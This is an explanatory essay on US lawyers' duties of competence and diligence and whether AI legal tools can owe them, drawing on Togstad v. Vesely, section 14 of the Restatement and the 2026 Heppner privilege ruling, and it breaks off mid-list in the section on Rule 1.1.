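# Lawyers' duties of competence and diligence to clients, and whether AI legal tools can owe them

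## Where lawyers' duties come from and what it means to owe one

A lawyer in the United States owes each client competence and diligence. Competence means bringing the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the client's matter reasonably needs. Diligence means pursuing the matter steadily and promptly. A client whose lawyer falls short can complain to the authority that licenses lawyers, sue for money, or both. AI software now does some of the work that these duties govern. It researches law, drafts documents and answers legal questions, sometimes for lawyers and sometimes for people without a lawyer. Whether such a tool, or the company that supplies it, can owe a client these duties depends on where the duties come from and what it takes to owe one.

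### The Model Rules and the courts that enforce them

Rules 1.1 and 1.3 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct set out the duties of competence and diligence. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national membership body for lawyers, adopted the Model Rules in August 1983. It had published its first code in 1908, borrowing mostly from Alabama's, and a second in 1969. None of these codes binds lawyers on its own. According to *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, from the legal technology site LawNext, each state may adopt, reject, ignore or modify the ABA's model, and a provision applies to a state's lawyers only once that state's high court adopts it.

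States were slow to adopt the Model Rules. The American Bar Association's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) lists adoptions from New Jersey in 1984 to Maine in 2009, and notes that Puerto Rico had not adopted them. Puerto Rico's Supreme Court has since adopted a code built on the ABA model, in force from January 2026. California, which is missing from the ABA's list, has had a new set of rules since November 2018. The stated purpose of the California Supreme Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) is to regulate lawyers' conduct "through discipline".

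Courts have the power to discipline lawyers because lawyers are officers of the courts. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Preface* on lawyer discipline claims an inherent power to set standards of conduct and to disbar, suspend, censure or reprimand those who breach them, and it describes a law licence as "a conditional privilege, revocable for cause". Discipline therefore works mainly through the licence, and states use separate bans on unlicensed practice to deal with people who never held one.

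A client's complaint may lead to an investigation, but the client has little control over the outcome. In Illinois, clients and former clients prompted 52% of disciplinary investigations in 2024, and neglect of the case was the most common grievance, at 25%, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration Disciplinary Commission's 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Few complaints end in a sanction. Ohio had 42,962 active lawyers in 2025 and received 4,306 grievances, but the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Disciplinary Case Statistics* show only 44 new formal complaints that year. Leaving aside defaults, the state's Supreme Court decided 19 cases, suspending 16 lawyers, reprimanding three and disbarring none. Disbarment was more common in Washington State, which disciplined 45 lawyers in 2025 and disbarred seven of them, according to the state bar's annual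 report, WSBA (2026).

A complaint also does not get a client compensated for bad work. The Model Rules have an introductory section called Scope, which ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a training pack from an association of in-house lawyers, reprints with the Rules. Under that section, a breach of a rule is a ground for discipline, but it should not by itself give anyone grounds to sue, or even create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty. The drafters said they worried that opponents would use the Rules as "procedural weapons". However, because the Rules set standards of conduct, a violation "may be evidence" under the same section that the lawyer fell below the standard a court would apply.

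Not all states have kept that concession, so the link between the professional rules and a client's lawsuit varies by state. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Scope* repeats it word for word, and the Supreme Court of Puerto Rico's *Rules of Professional Conduct of Puerto Rico* (2025) repeat it almost exactly. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1994), as amended in 2007, drop it and provide that nothing in the Rules adds to a lawyer's substantive legal duties.

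### Four sources of duty

A lawyer's duties to a client come from professional rules, negligence law, fiduciary law and contract. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners, gathered much of this law in its *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, published in 2000, which courts often follow. Section 16, as quoted in *The Attorney-Client Relationship*, a chapter of law school course notes, requires a lawyer to advance the client's lawful objectives, to act "with reasonable competence and diligence", to protect the client's confidences and property, to avoid improper conflicts of interest, to deal honestly, and to keep valid contractual promises. The chapter's answer to whether the relationship is contractual, fiduciary or something else is "why do you ask?" The reason for asking matters because the answer changes who can sue and for what.

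Negligence is the usual basis for a malpractice suit. The Restatement's test is whether the lawyer used the competence and diligence that lawyers normally exercise in similar circumstances, the same two terms used in the professional rules. Besides a duty and its breach, the client must prove that the breach caused a loss, which a disciplinary authority need not do. Wolfram's *A Cautionary Tale* (2006) describes how demanding the client's burden of proof is. The client normally needs an expert witness to testify that the work was substandard, unless the failure is plain, such as filing a claim after the legal deadline. New York and California require proof that the client would have done better but for the negligence, while apparently most states require only that the negligence was a substantial factor in the loss. Under the stricter test, a lawyer who negligently misses the deadline on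 a hopeless claim owes no damages.

Fiduciary law is based on loyalty, and it holds lawyers to special duties because clients entrust their affairs to them. Wolfram, who was the Restatement's chief reporter, came to think that courts had extended this idea too far. In his view, most fiduciary claims for damages repeat what a negligence claim already covers and demand the same proof of causation and loss. He would cut back those claims but keep the remedies that negligence law lacks. A court can order a disloyal lawyer to give up some or all of the fee without proof of harm to the client. It can also impose a constructive trust, which treats the lawyer as holding property for the client and compels its return. When the dispute concerns a business deal between lawyer and client, the lawyer has to prove that the deal was fair. These remedies are strong, but ordinary careless work does not usually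 entitle a client to them. Wolfram notes that Connecticut's highest court has held that negligence alone is not automatically a fiduciary breach.

Contract plays a limited part. Lawyers seldom promise a particular result, so clients seldom succeed in suing them for breaking such a promise. Some courts let a client plead that careless work broke an implied promise of care, and Virginia's has treated malpractice as essentially a contract claim, so clients there cannot recover punitive damages under tort law.

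| Source | Who enforces it | What they must show | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional rules | The state's high court and its disciplinary bodies, often after a client complains | Breach of a rule | Reprimand, suspension, disbarment |
| Negligence law | The client, by suing | Duty, breach, causation and loss | Damages |
| Fiduciary law | The client, by suing | Breach of the duty of loyalty; harm too if the client wants damages | Damages, forfeited fees, return of property |
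| Contract | The client, by suing | A broken promise | Usually damages |

Only the professional rules depend on a licence. Negligence and contract law apply to people and companies generally, and fiduciary law applies to trustees and agents as well as lawyers. A company without a law licence could therefore owe its users duties under negligence, contract or fiduciary law even if Rule 1.1 does not apply to it.

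### The four parts of owing a duty

A duty that one person owes another is defined by whom it binds, whom it benefits, what it requires, and who can enforce it and how. Philosophers call such a duty directed because it is owed to someone in particular. Rule 1.1 requires the lawyer to do competent work for the client's benefit, and the state's high court enforces it against the lawyer's licence. Negligence law requires much the same work for the same client's benefit, but the client enforces that duty by suing the lawyer for money. A single careless brief can breach both duties, which may lead to two separate proceedings or none at all.

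A lawyer can make a mistake without owing a duty to everyone who loses by it, as a New Jersey dispute over two wills shows. Anthony Boyadjis, a lawyer, misread the existing wills of two elderly brothers and told one of them that all their nieces and nephews stood to inherit, when only two did. He then drafted new wills that left the surviving brother only personal property, although the brothers had wanted him to inherit the whole estate. Boyadjis admitted both mistakes. After both brothers had died, their niece Helen, who would have inherited under the old wills, sued him for malpractice with her mother, Alice. In January 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held in *Despina Alice Christakos v. Anthony A. Boyadjis, Esq.* (2026) that Boyadjis had owed Helen no duty of care. He had never invited her to rely on his advice, and there was no clear and convincing evidence that the brothers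 had told him they meant to benefit her. Alice, whom the new wills did name, kept her claim.

Under the test that the New Jersey Supreme Court took from the Restatement for cases like Alice's, a non-client harmed by bad legal work can sue only if the lawyer knows that benefiting that person is a main aim of the work, the suit would not significantly impair the lawyer's service to the client, and nobody else is likely to enforce the lawyer's obligations. The last condition is explicitly about enforcement, since a client who has died cannot sue.

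With AI tools, it is easiest to confuse what a duty requires with whom it binds. Suppose a program drafts a court complaint that states the right claims, cites real cases that support them, and is ready three weeks before the deadline. The draft is what a competent and diligent lawyer would have produced, but it is no evidence that the program is bound by a duty. If next month's draft is wrong, the program has no licence to suspend and no bank account from which to collect damages. Similarly, nobody thinks an electronic calendar owes the client diligence because it never misses a filing date. A lawyer who ignores the calendar's reminder still owes the client diligence, even while failing to provide it.

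Test scores for legal AI are therefore evidence about only one of the four parts. A tool could outperform most lawyers without owing any duty, and poor scores would not show that a tool could never owe one, since incompetent lawyers still owe duties to their clients.

### How language models write legal text, and why they invent cases

Most current AI legal tools run on large language models. Such a model is first trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to give useful answers. It writes a memo by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding it to the text so far. Many legal products also fetch statutes and cases from a database for the model to use, but the prediction step doesn't check that a case exists. Because legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, reporter, page and year, a model can easily produce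 a flawless-looking citation to a case that doesn't exist. A false statement presented as fact in this way is called a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to two stages. In initial training, a model has no way to tell false statements from true ones, so some errors follow from the statistics alone. Later, the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a one-in-five chance of naming the correct case averages 0.2 points by answering and zero by admitting ignorance. The incentives in legal work are roughly the reverse, since a gap in the research takes some time to fill, while an invented precedent can ruin a filing. Kalai and colleagues propose rescoring established benchmarks so that they stop penalizing expressions of uncertainty.

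Giving a model the right documents reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes hallucination as plausible language with too little grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge, and notes that older translation and summarization systems also hallucinated, even though they had the source text. A legal tool can find a real case and misstate what the court held, which is harder to spot than an invented case.

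### Three arrangements

Suppose a tenant facing eviction has five days to respond under local law, but an AI legal tool gives the deadline as ten days. Who can catch such an error, and who is responsible for it, depends on how the tool reaches the person with the legal problem.

If the tenant's lawyer uses the tool, the lawyer still owes the tenant the usual duties of competence and diligence. The lawyer has the training to check the deadline, and if the lawyer fails to catch a wrong date, the tenant has a person to complain about and to sue.

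If the tenant uses the tool alone, there may be nobody to notice until the court enters judgment by default. With no lawyer involved, only the software and its vendor might owe the tenant a duty, and who owes what is least settled in this situation.

In the third arrangement, the tenant hires a licensed firm that delivers its service mainly through AI, with people supervising the system or reviewing some of its output. The firm clearly owes the tenant duties of competence and diligence, because it has taken the tenant on as a client and holds a licence that a regulator can withdraw. It is harder to say what those duties require when the firm's staff may never read most of what it sends out.

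### The scale of unmet need

People often use an AI legal tool on their own because they have no realistic chance of getting a lawyer. The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes, but not to people in civil cases, such as those about evictions, debts and custody. The main federal funder of civil legal aid is the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), an independent nonprofit that Congress created in 1974. It funds 129 local organizations, whose LSC-funded clients must have incomes at or below 125% of the federal poverty line, which is $41,250 for a family of four in most of the country in 2026.

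According to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs* (2026), those organizations helped 6.4 million people in 2024 and turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask. The corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* puts the number turned away at close to two million. The most quoted figure, that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, comes from a 2021 survey by the research organization NORC (Slosar, *The Justice Gap*, 2022).

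The LSC publishes these numbers while requesting $2.14 billion, up from its current $540 million, so it may have an incentive to overstate the shortage. But the count of people turned away probably understates it, because it leaves out people who never approached a legal aid office and people who earn slightly too much to qualify but too little to hire a lawyer. Public funding is unlikely to close the gap soon. In April 2026 the White House proposed ending the LSC's grants and giving it $21 million to shut down.

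Supporters of consumer-facing tools argue from these figures that it is fair to compare a chatbot with the help people get now, which is mostly too little or none. Critics can start from the same figures, because the tenant with no lawyer is also the one least likely to know that the deadline was five days and least able to recover from missing it.

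## How a person becomes a lawyer's client, and whether a chatbot user can

Most of what a lawyer owes a person depends on whether that person is a client. The Restatement's introductory note, quoted by UMKC School of Law, separates clients, "to whom lawyers owe many duties", from non-clients, to whom they owe few. A tenant who got the wrong eviction deadline from a lawyer will usually have to prove a lawyer-client relationship before the quality of the advice matters. If the deadline came from a chatbot, the tenant would have to prove the same relationship even though no lawyer gave the advice.

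### The section 14 test

The usual test comes from section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers. *Forming the Attorney-Client Relationship*, a book chapter, treats that section as clarifying the older case law. A person must first show a lawyer that they want the lawyer to provide legal services. The lawyer must then either show consent or fail to refuse while knowing, or having good reason to know, that the person is reasonably relying on the lawyer for those services. A court with the power to do so can also appoint a lawyer for someone, which creates the relationship even if the lawyer did not want the work.

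A person can become a lawyer's client without signing or paying anything. The test is what each side's words and conduct conveyed to the other, so private thoughts matter little. The book chapter *Creating an Attorney-Client Relationship* quotes the rule that a person's belief that they have a lawyer cannot by itself create the relationship. Likewise, a lawyer who privately intends to decline a case but never says so is in a weak position to deny the relationship.

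Two of the Restatement's illustrations concern whether a person can become a client when the lawyer never agreed to take the case. In one, a man writes to a lawyer asking for help with a medical malpractice suit, the lawyer never answers, and the time limit for suing runs out a year later. The man did not become a client, because silence alone gave him no reasonable ground for relying on the lawyer. In the other, a person facing a traffic hearing in ten days phones a lawyer who regularly handles such cases. The secretary asks for the papers without mentioning that the lawyer still has to decide whether to take the case, and the lawyer declines only on the day before the hearing. A jury could find that the caller had become a client, because the office's conduct and the short deadline made the caller's reliance reasonable.

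*When Less Is Not More*, guidance for lawyers from the insurer CNA, says the risk of taking on a client by accident is substantial, although lawyers tend to regard the accidental client as an urban legend. Its examples include helping out a friend and answering questions through a firm's website or on social media.

### Togstad v. Vesely

The best-known accidental client is Joan Togstad, from the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980). In August 1971 her husband, John, entered the hospital with severe headaches, and tests found a large aneurysm, a bulge in the weakened wall of an artery. His surgeon, Paul Blake, implanted a clamp in his neck to close the artery over several days. Early on August 29 a nurse found John unable to speak or move. The resident physician did not adjust the clamp, and Blake arrived and opened it about an hour later. John could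 no longer speak, and his right arm and leg were severely paralyzed.

About 14 months after John entered hospital, Joan went to see a lawyer named Jerre Miller, whom neither of them had met before. The meeting lasted 45 minutes to an hour. She described what the nurses had said and done, and Miller took notes and asked questions. She brought no medical records, and he did not ask for permission to get them. They did not discuss a fee, and he never sent a bill.

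According to Joan, Miller said he did not think the couple had a case but would talk to his partner. When she heard nothing for a few days, she concluded that the partner agreed, and she waited a year before consulting another lawyer. She said Miller never mentioned Minnesota's two-year limit for medical malpractice suits. Counting from the morning of the paralysis, as both sides did at trial, she had almost eleven months left to sue when she met Miller, so the limit had passed by the time she consulted another lawyer.

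Miller remembered the meeting differently, testifying that he had told her only that he saw no case his firm would be interested in taking. He said he also told her that the firm lacked expertise in medical malpractice and that she should see another lawyer promptly if she wanted a second opinion. He recalled phoning a specialist, Charles Hvass, a couple of days later. Hvass testified for Miller's side but did not remember the call. He conceded that a lawyer giving an opinion on such a claim 14 months after the event should, with "ordinary care and diligence", mention the two-year limit.

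The jury found that Joan and Miller had a lawyer-client relationship, that Miller's advice was negligent, and that the Togstads would otherwise have won a suit against Blake. It awarded John $610,500 and Joan $39,000. The Minnesota Supreme Court affirmed. It refused to subtract the fee the couple would have paid Miller for winning the suit against Blake, reasoning that they had since had to pay to sue Miller.

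Earlier Minnesota decisions had mostly analyzed the relationship as a contract, while a law review article urged the court to use negligence principles. The court declined to choose, because Joan's evidence satisfied both:

- On the tort theory, a relationship arises whenever someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances in which a reasonable person would rely on it. The lawyer must be able to foresee that careless advice might injure the person.
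- On the contract theory, the lawyer must give the advice at someone's request. As Joan had paid nothing, she also had to show reliance under promissory estoppel, the doctrine by which courts enforce a promise that nobody paid for because someone reasonably relied on it.

The case shows what a jury may find, but a different jury could have believed Miller. On appeal the court had to assume that Joan's testimony was true, and it admitted that her evidence about when she saw the second lawyer was weak. Even so, the ruling distinguishes declining a case from advising on it. One of Miller's own experts testified that a lawyer who is only deciding whether to take a case need only say no, but that a lawyer asked for an opinion on the merits must first check the hospital records and consult an expert. Miller never agreed to sue anybody, but by giving an opinion he consented, in section 14's terms,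 to provide one.

### Prospective clients and limited jobs

Miller thought he was having a preliminary talk with a potential client. The ABA added Model Rule 1.18 in 2002 to cover that stage, and the Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board's *MN Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) contain Minnesota's version. Anyone who consults a lawyer about possibly becoming a client is a prospective client. The lawyer must generally keep what the person said confidential, even if the person never hires the lawyer. A lawyer who learned something that could significantly harm the person generally cannot represent the other side in the same matter. The ABA's comments add that a lawyer who helps a prospective client with the merits of a problem must do so competently. These protections do not cover someone who sends a lawyer an unsolicited email with no reason to expect a response.

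A lawyer can also agree to do only part of a job if the limit is reasonable in the circumstances and the client gives informed consent (Rule 1.2(c)). The tenant could hire a lawyer just to work out the deadline for responding, then attend the hearing alone. Under the ABA's comments, the work could be limited to a short phone call about a common and fairly simple legal problem, as long as the call is long enough to produce advice the client can rely on. Competence requires less preparation for a limited job, but the lawyer still has to get the tenant's deadline right.

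These rules matter for chatbots because a typical chatbot exchange resembles a limited job, with one question, one answer, no fee and no continuing commitment. A vendor therefore cannot reject the comparison with lawyers just because the exchange was brief or free, since Joan Togstad's exchange with a lawyer was both.

### What a client is owed

Once the relationship exists, competence and diligence come with a set of other duties. Minnesota's rules, which largely follow the ABA's numbering, cover those that section 16 of the Restatement also names: confidentiality (Rule 1.6), conflicts of interest, some of which the client can consent to (Rules 1.7 and 1.8), and care of the client's property (Rule 1.15). They also require a lawyer to:

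- follow the client's decisions about the aims of the case, including whether to settle or how to plead (Rule 1.2);
- keep the client informed, and explain matters well enough for the client to make decisions (Rule 1.4);
- charge no unreasonable fee (Rule 1.5);
- on withdrawing, take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice and handing over papers (Rule 1.16).

According to *Forming the Attorney-Client Relationship*, the duty of competence and the fiduciary obligations continue until the lawyer finishes the task or the client or a court releases the lawyer. The relationship can also end when the client should have understood that no more help was coming. The duty of confidentiality continues after the relationship ends.

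A lawyer is mostly free to refuse a client. Under the Model Rules, however, a lawyer who accepts one cannot ask the client to agree in advance to limit the lawyer's liability for malpractice, unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement.

### Putting a chatbot in Miller's chair

Suppose Joan Togstad had typed her story into a chatbot, and it had replied that the facts did not suggest malpractice but did not mention a two-year limit. Suppose she had then believed it and let the deadline pass.

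She has done almost everything that section 14 requires of a client. She described her problem, asked for legal advice and relied on what she got. But section 14 requires her to show her intention "to a lawyer", and neither the software nor the company that supplies it holds a law licence.

Consent is also missing when a chatbot answers a legal question. A lawyer can decline to answer, so a lawyer's answer is good evidence that the lawyer chose to take on the work. A chatbot will answer almost anything a user types, so its answer is little evidence that anyone accepted her as a client. Whether software can consent at all is part of the larger question of legal personhood. In Texas, where the relationship depends on contract, forming a contract takes at least two persons with the capacity to make one, according to a continuing-education paper from UTCLE. The vendor has that capacity, but a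 company without a law licence cannot become a lawyer by agreeing to act as one.

| Element of section 14 | Joan Togstad and Miller | A chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| The person shows that they want legal services | She described the events and asked what to do | Usually met |
| The other party is a lawyer | Miller was licensed in Minnesota | Not met by the software or the vendor |
| The lawyer consents | Miller gave his opinion | Not met |
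| Or the lawyer fails to refuse, and the person reasonably relies | On her account, he never qualified the opinion | The user may rely, but there is no lawyer who failed to refuse |
| Or a court appoints the lawyer | Did not arise | Not available |

A chatbot user may become a client if a law firm runs the chatbot. Under the Restatement's comments, a secretary or other agent with authority can communicate a lawyer's consent, and a firm that uses a chatbot to greet potential clients on its website gives it a similar role. The Florida Bar warned firms about this in Ethics Opinion 24-1 (2024), advising them to be wary of an "overly welcoming" chatbot that might give legal advice or fail to identify itself as a chatbot. If a visitor becomes a client this way, the firm and its lawyers owe the duties of competence and diligence, and the chatbot does not.

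Joan loses the same claim in both versions, so it may seem arbitrary that the licence matters so much. The tort theory in *Togstad* would fit the chatbot version well if "attorney" were replaced with a broader term, since she sought and received legal advice and relied on it. A court could use that reasoning to hold a vendor to ordinary care. But Joan would then be an injured user of a product or service, and nobody would owe her a lawyer's other duties unless some other law imposed them.

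### Disclaimers and reasonable reliance

Vendors commonly disclaim legal advice in their terms of use, but their products still answer legal questions in detail. A lawyer can normally prevent a lawyer-client relationship from forming by clearly refusing it. Under the Restatement's test, a lawyer who plainly says "I am not representing you" has shown a lack of consent and given the other person a reason not to rely on the lawyer.

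Lawyers' disclaimers do not always work. In Formal Opinion 10-457 (2010), on lawyers' websites, the ABA's ethics committee advised that a warning must be understandable, well placed and not misleading, and that a lawyer may undercut it by acting inconsistently with it. In *Barton v. United States District Court* (2005), the federal appeals court for the western states considered an online questionnaire that a law firm had posted for people who thought the antidepressant Paxil had harmed them. To submit it, they had to tick a box agreeing that they were not requesting legal advice or forming a lawyer-client relationship. The court held that privilege could still protect their answers, because they had filled in the form hoping to get a lawyer and the box did not state that their answers would not be confidential. The court did not decide whether the firm owed the respondents competent work,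 but its ruling suggests that judges will read such a box as an ordinary person would.

By the same reasoning, where a chatbot's disclaimer appears should matter. The court stressed that, in Joan's account of the meeting, Miller had not qualified his opinion by urging her to see someone else. A user warned beside the chatbot's answer that time limits may apply and that she should see a lawyer promptly would be in the position Miller described. If the warning were only a sentence in terms of use she had accepted months earlier, she would be closer to the position Joan described.

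A reasonable person knows that a chatbot is software and has probably heard by now that such software invents things, which counts against the user. In her favor, vendors design chatbots so that people will trust them. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado observed that these systems "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to disclose sensitive information (Braswell, 2026). A specific, confident answer that fits the user's facts may well persuade someone who cannot afford a second opinion. Calling every such person unreasonable would be odd, particularly when the vendor advertises the product's skill at law.

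None of this makes the user a client, though, because under section 14 reasonable reliance can make someone a client only when there is a lawyer who has neither agreed nor refused to act. Whether the reliance was reasonable matters more in an ordinary negligence claim against the vendor, where the disclaimer may also affect the damages the user can recover.

### United States v. Heppner

Judge Jed Rakoff's opinion in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a fraud case in the federal court in Manhattan, is the closest a court has come to ruling on the relationship between a user and a chatbot. The dispute concerned attorney-client privilege, a rule of evidence that lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent. Rakoff believed no American court had yet decided whether the privilege covers a person's exchanges with a public AI platform about a pending criminal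 investigation.

Bradley Heppner was an executive of GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company. Prosecutors charged him in October 2025 with defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had created them after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was a target. The documents set out a defense strategy and factual and legal arguments he might make. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the contents with them. They argued that privilege applied because he had given Claude information from them, had prepared the documents in order to talk to them, and had then shared the contents.

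Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench on February 10, 2026, and gave his reasons a week later. Privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, kept confidential by the client, and made to get or give legal advice. He found that the documents lacked at least two of these elements and perhaps all three.

Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not communications with a lawyer. He did not claim that Claude was one, and Rakoff thought this alone settled the matter. Rakoff also considered the argument that typing into a chatbot is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. He replied that using a word processor is not privileged in itself, and that the comparison made Heppner's position worse. All recognized privileges, he wrote, require "a trusting human relationship", which here means a relationship "with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary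 duties and is subject to ...". He took this language from *Against an AI Privilege*, a 2025 essay by Ira Robbins. Rakoff concluded that no such relationship "exists, or could exist" between a user and a platform like Claude.

Heppner's exchanges with Claude were also not confidential. Users of Claude had accepted a privacy policy under which Anthropic collected what they typed and what Claude replied, used it for training, and could disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing it.

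Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. But because he had acted on his own initiative, Rakoff thought the relevant question was whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. The evidence for that disclaimer was rather thin. The government had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it answered that it was not a lawyer and that a user should consult one. The opinion mentions no such warning in Heppner's own sessions, which had produced something that looks a lot like legal advice.

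Rakoff left open whether privilege could cover a client's use of AI on a lawyer's instructions. Had Heppner's lawyers directed him to use Claude, he wrote, it might "arguably" have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision that extended privilege to a client's talks with an accountant helping the client's lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) advises businesses to set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers. It argues that without this arrangement, the ruling's reasoning applies to some business-grade services as well as consumer ones.

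Heppner also lost under the work-product doctrine, a separate protection for material prepared for litigation. Rakoff reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not prepared the documents or asked for them, and they conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from the same court, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had extended the protection to material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction.

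A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-GWG Holdings Chair Found Guilty of Looting $150 Million*, 2026), and he had still not been sentenced in late October (Kelly, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, 2026). Federal defendants normally can't appeal until they are sentenced, so any appeal over the Claude documents is probably still to come.

### What the ruling implies about duty

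In *Heppner*, Rakoff decided whether prosecutors could read some documents. Nobody asked him to decide whether Anthropic or Claude owed Heppner competent work, and he did not. He refused privilege partly because no professional with fiduciary duties was involved, so he assumed that Claude owed no such duties. That assumption was not a holding, so a vendor could not properly cite *Heppner* as proof that it owes its users nothing.

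Privilege and duty can also exist without each other elsewhere in the law. Accountants owe their clients careful work and can be liable for damages if they do it badly, yet federal courts recognize no accountant-client privilege. The people who filled in the Paxil questionnaire could have privilege without having become the firm's clients. The loss of privilege in *Heppner* is therefore weak evidence about duty.

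Rakoff's remark that a trusting human relationship "could" never exist with a chatbot is still likely to influence other judges, and it agrees with section 14 on who counts as a lawyer's client. Legislatures and courts create the licensing and discipline he cites, and could in principle extend them to new kinds of provider. The requirement that the relationship be human is harder to extend, and Rakoff does not explain why it is necessary if the other conditions hold. He left open the possibility of privilege when AI is used under a lawyer's direction, but even then the software would have no duties of its own. The privilege would come from the lawyer, who would also owe the duties of competence and diligence.

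### The critics and the later rulings

Critics have mostly attacked the ruling for its effect on people who need cheap legal help. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and a threat to the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. They open with a defendant who uses an AI translator and, on their reading of the decision, loses the privilege. The example is pointed because the *Kovel* court itself compared the accountant to an interpreter who helps a client talk to a lawyer. Bridget Mary McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association and a former chief justice of Michigan, has also criticized the ruling. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff against her and others, arguing that generative AI acts as a participant in a conversation.

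I would separate the grounds here.

The confidentiality ground is the easiest to dispute, because so much ordinary writing now passes through some company's servers. The ground that Claude is not a lawyer is much harder to dispute.

Other courts have protected AI chats, all under the work-product doctrine. On the day of Rakoff's bench ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a self-represented plaintiff had used AI to prepare her case. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work-Product Protection*, he denied the defendants' requests for material about that use. He reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading information to one waived protection, hardly any modern drafting would be protected.

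In *Morgan*, Archie Morgan was suing his former employer for discrimination without a lawyer, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using. Braswell held that the federal work-product rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate. She also rejected the idea that storage by a third party ends all privacy, asking whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up confidentiality. But she required Morgan to name the tool, since he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy, and barred him from putting the company's confidential information into mainstream chatbots.

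Two state courts followed in June 2026. The Texas Business Court protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The next day, a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account in *Assini v. Hayward*. That judge, too, distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

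These rulings help users keep their chats private, but they don't make a chatbot a lawyer, and if anything they suggest that it isn't one. Patti protected the plaintiff's material because the AI was a tool, so using it did not disclose the material to another person. In Braswell's account, the self-represented litigant does the advocate's job and the AI is equipment. Such a litigant has nobody to sue for malpractice when the work goes wrong.

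Some people would prefer a new privilege designed for AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on X in June 2025 that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and raised the need for an "AI privilege". Private chats do become public in court, and Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on the growing number of Americans to whom this has happened. But Altman's comparison covers only part of what a client gets from a lawyer. The law protects a client's confidences so that the client will speak frankly to someone who must then use the information competently and loyally. If Joan Togstad had consulted a chatbot, a privilege could have kept her conversation secret, but she might still have had no one who owed her a warning about the two-year limit.

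## Competence under Rule 1.1, and how AI tools measure up to it

According to Joan Togstad, Jerre Miller told her she had no case without looking at the hospital records or mentioning the time limit for suing. Today both omissions would raise a question under Rule 1.1, which requires lawyers to represent clients competently, with "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the job. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2016) and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.1 Competence* have nearly identical wording.

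Competence became an explicit ethical duty only after 1970, according to *Competence*, an annotated edition of the rule. The ABA's 1969 code required competence without defining it, so disciplinary agencies relied mainly on the code's provisions about neglect and inadequate preparation. Rule 1.1 later defined competence.

### The four elements

For the tenant with five days to respond to an eviction suit, a lawyer with the necessary knowledge is one who knows the local eviction statute or where to look it up. Skill lets the lawyer apply the statute, for example by noticing that the landlord's notice demands the wrong amount of rent and drafting an answer that raises the mistake as a defense. A thorough lawyer also reads the whole lease and asks about repairs, receipts and anything the landlord promised. Preparation means doing all this before the hearing, with the documents in order and some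 idea of what the landlord will argue.

How much of each the lawyer needs depends on the matter. The ABA's comments to the rule list the relevant factors:

- how complex and specialized the matter is;
- the lawyer's general experience;
- the lawyer's training and experience in the field;
- how much preparation and study the lawyer can give the matter;
- whether the lawyer could feasibly consult a lawyer of established competence, bring one in, or refer the client to one.

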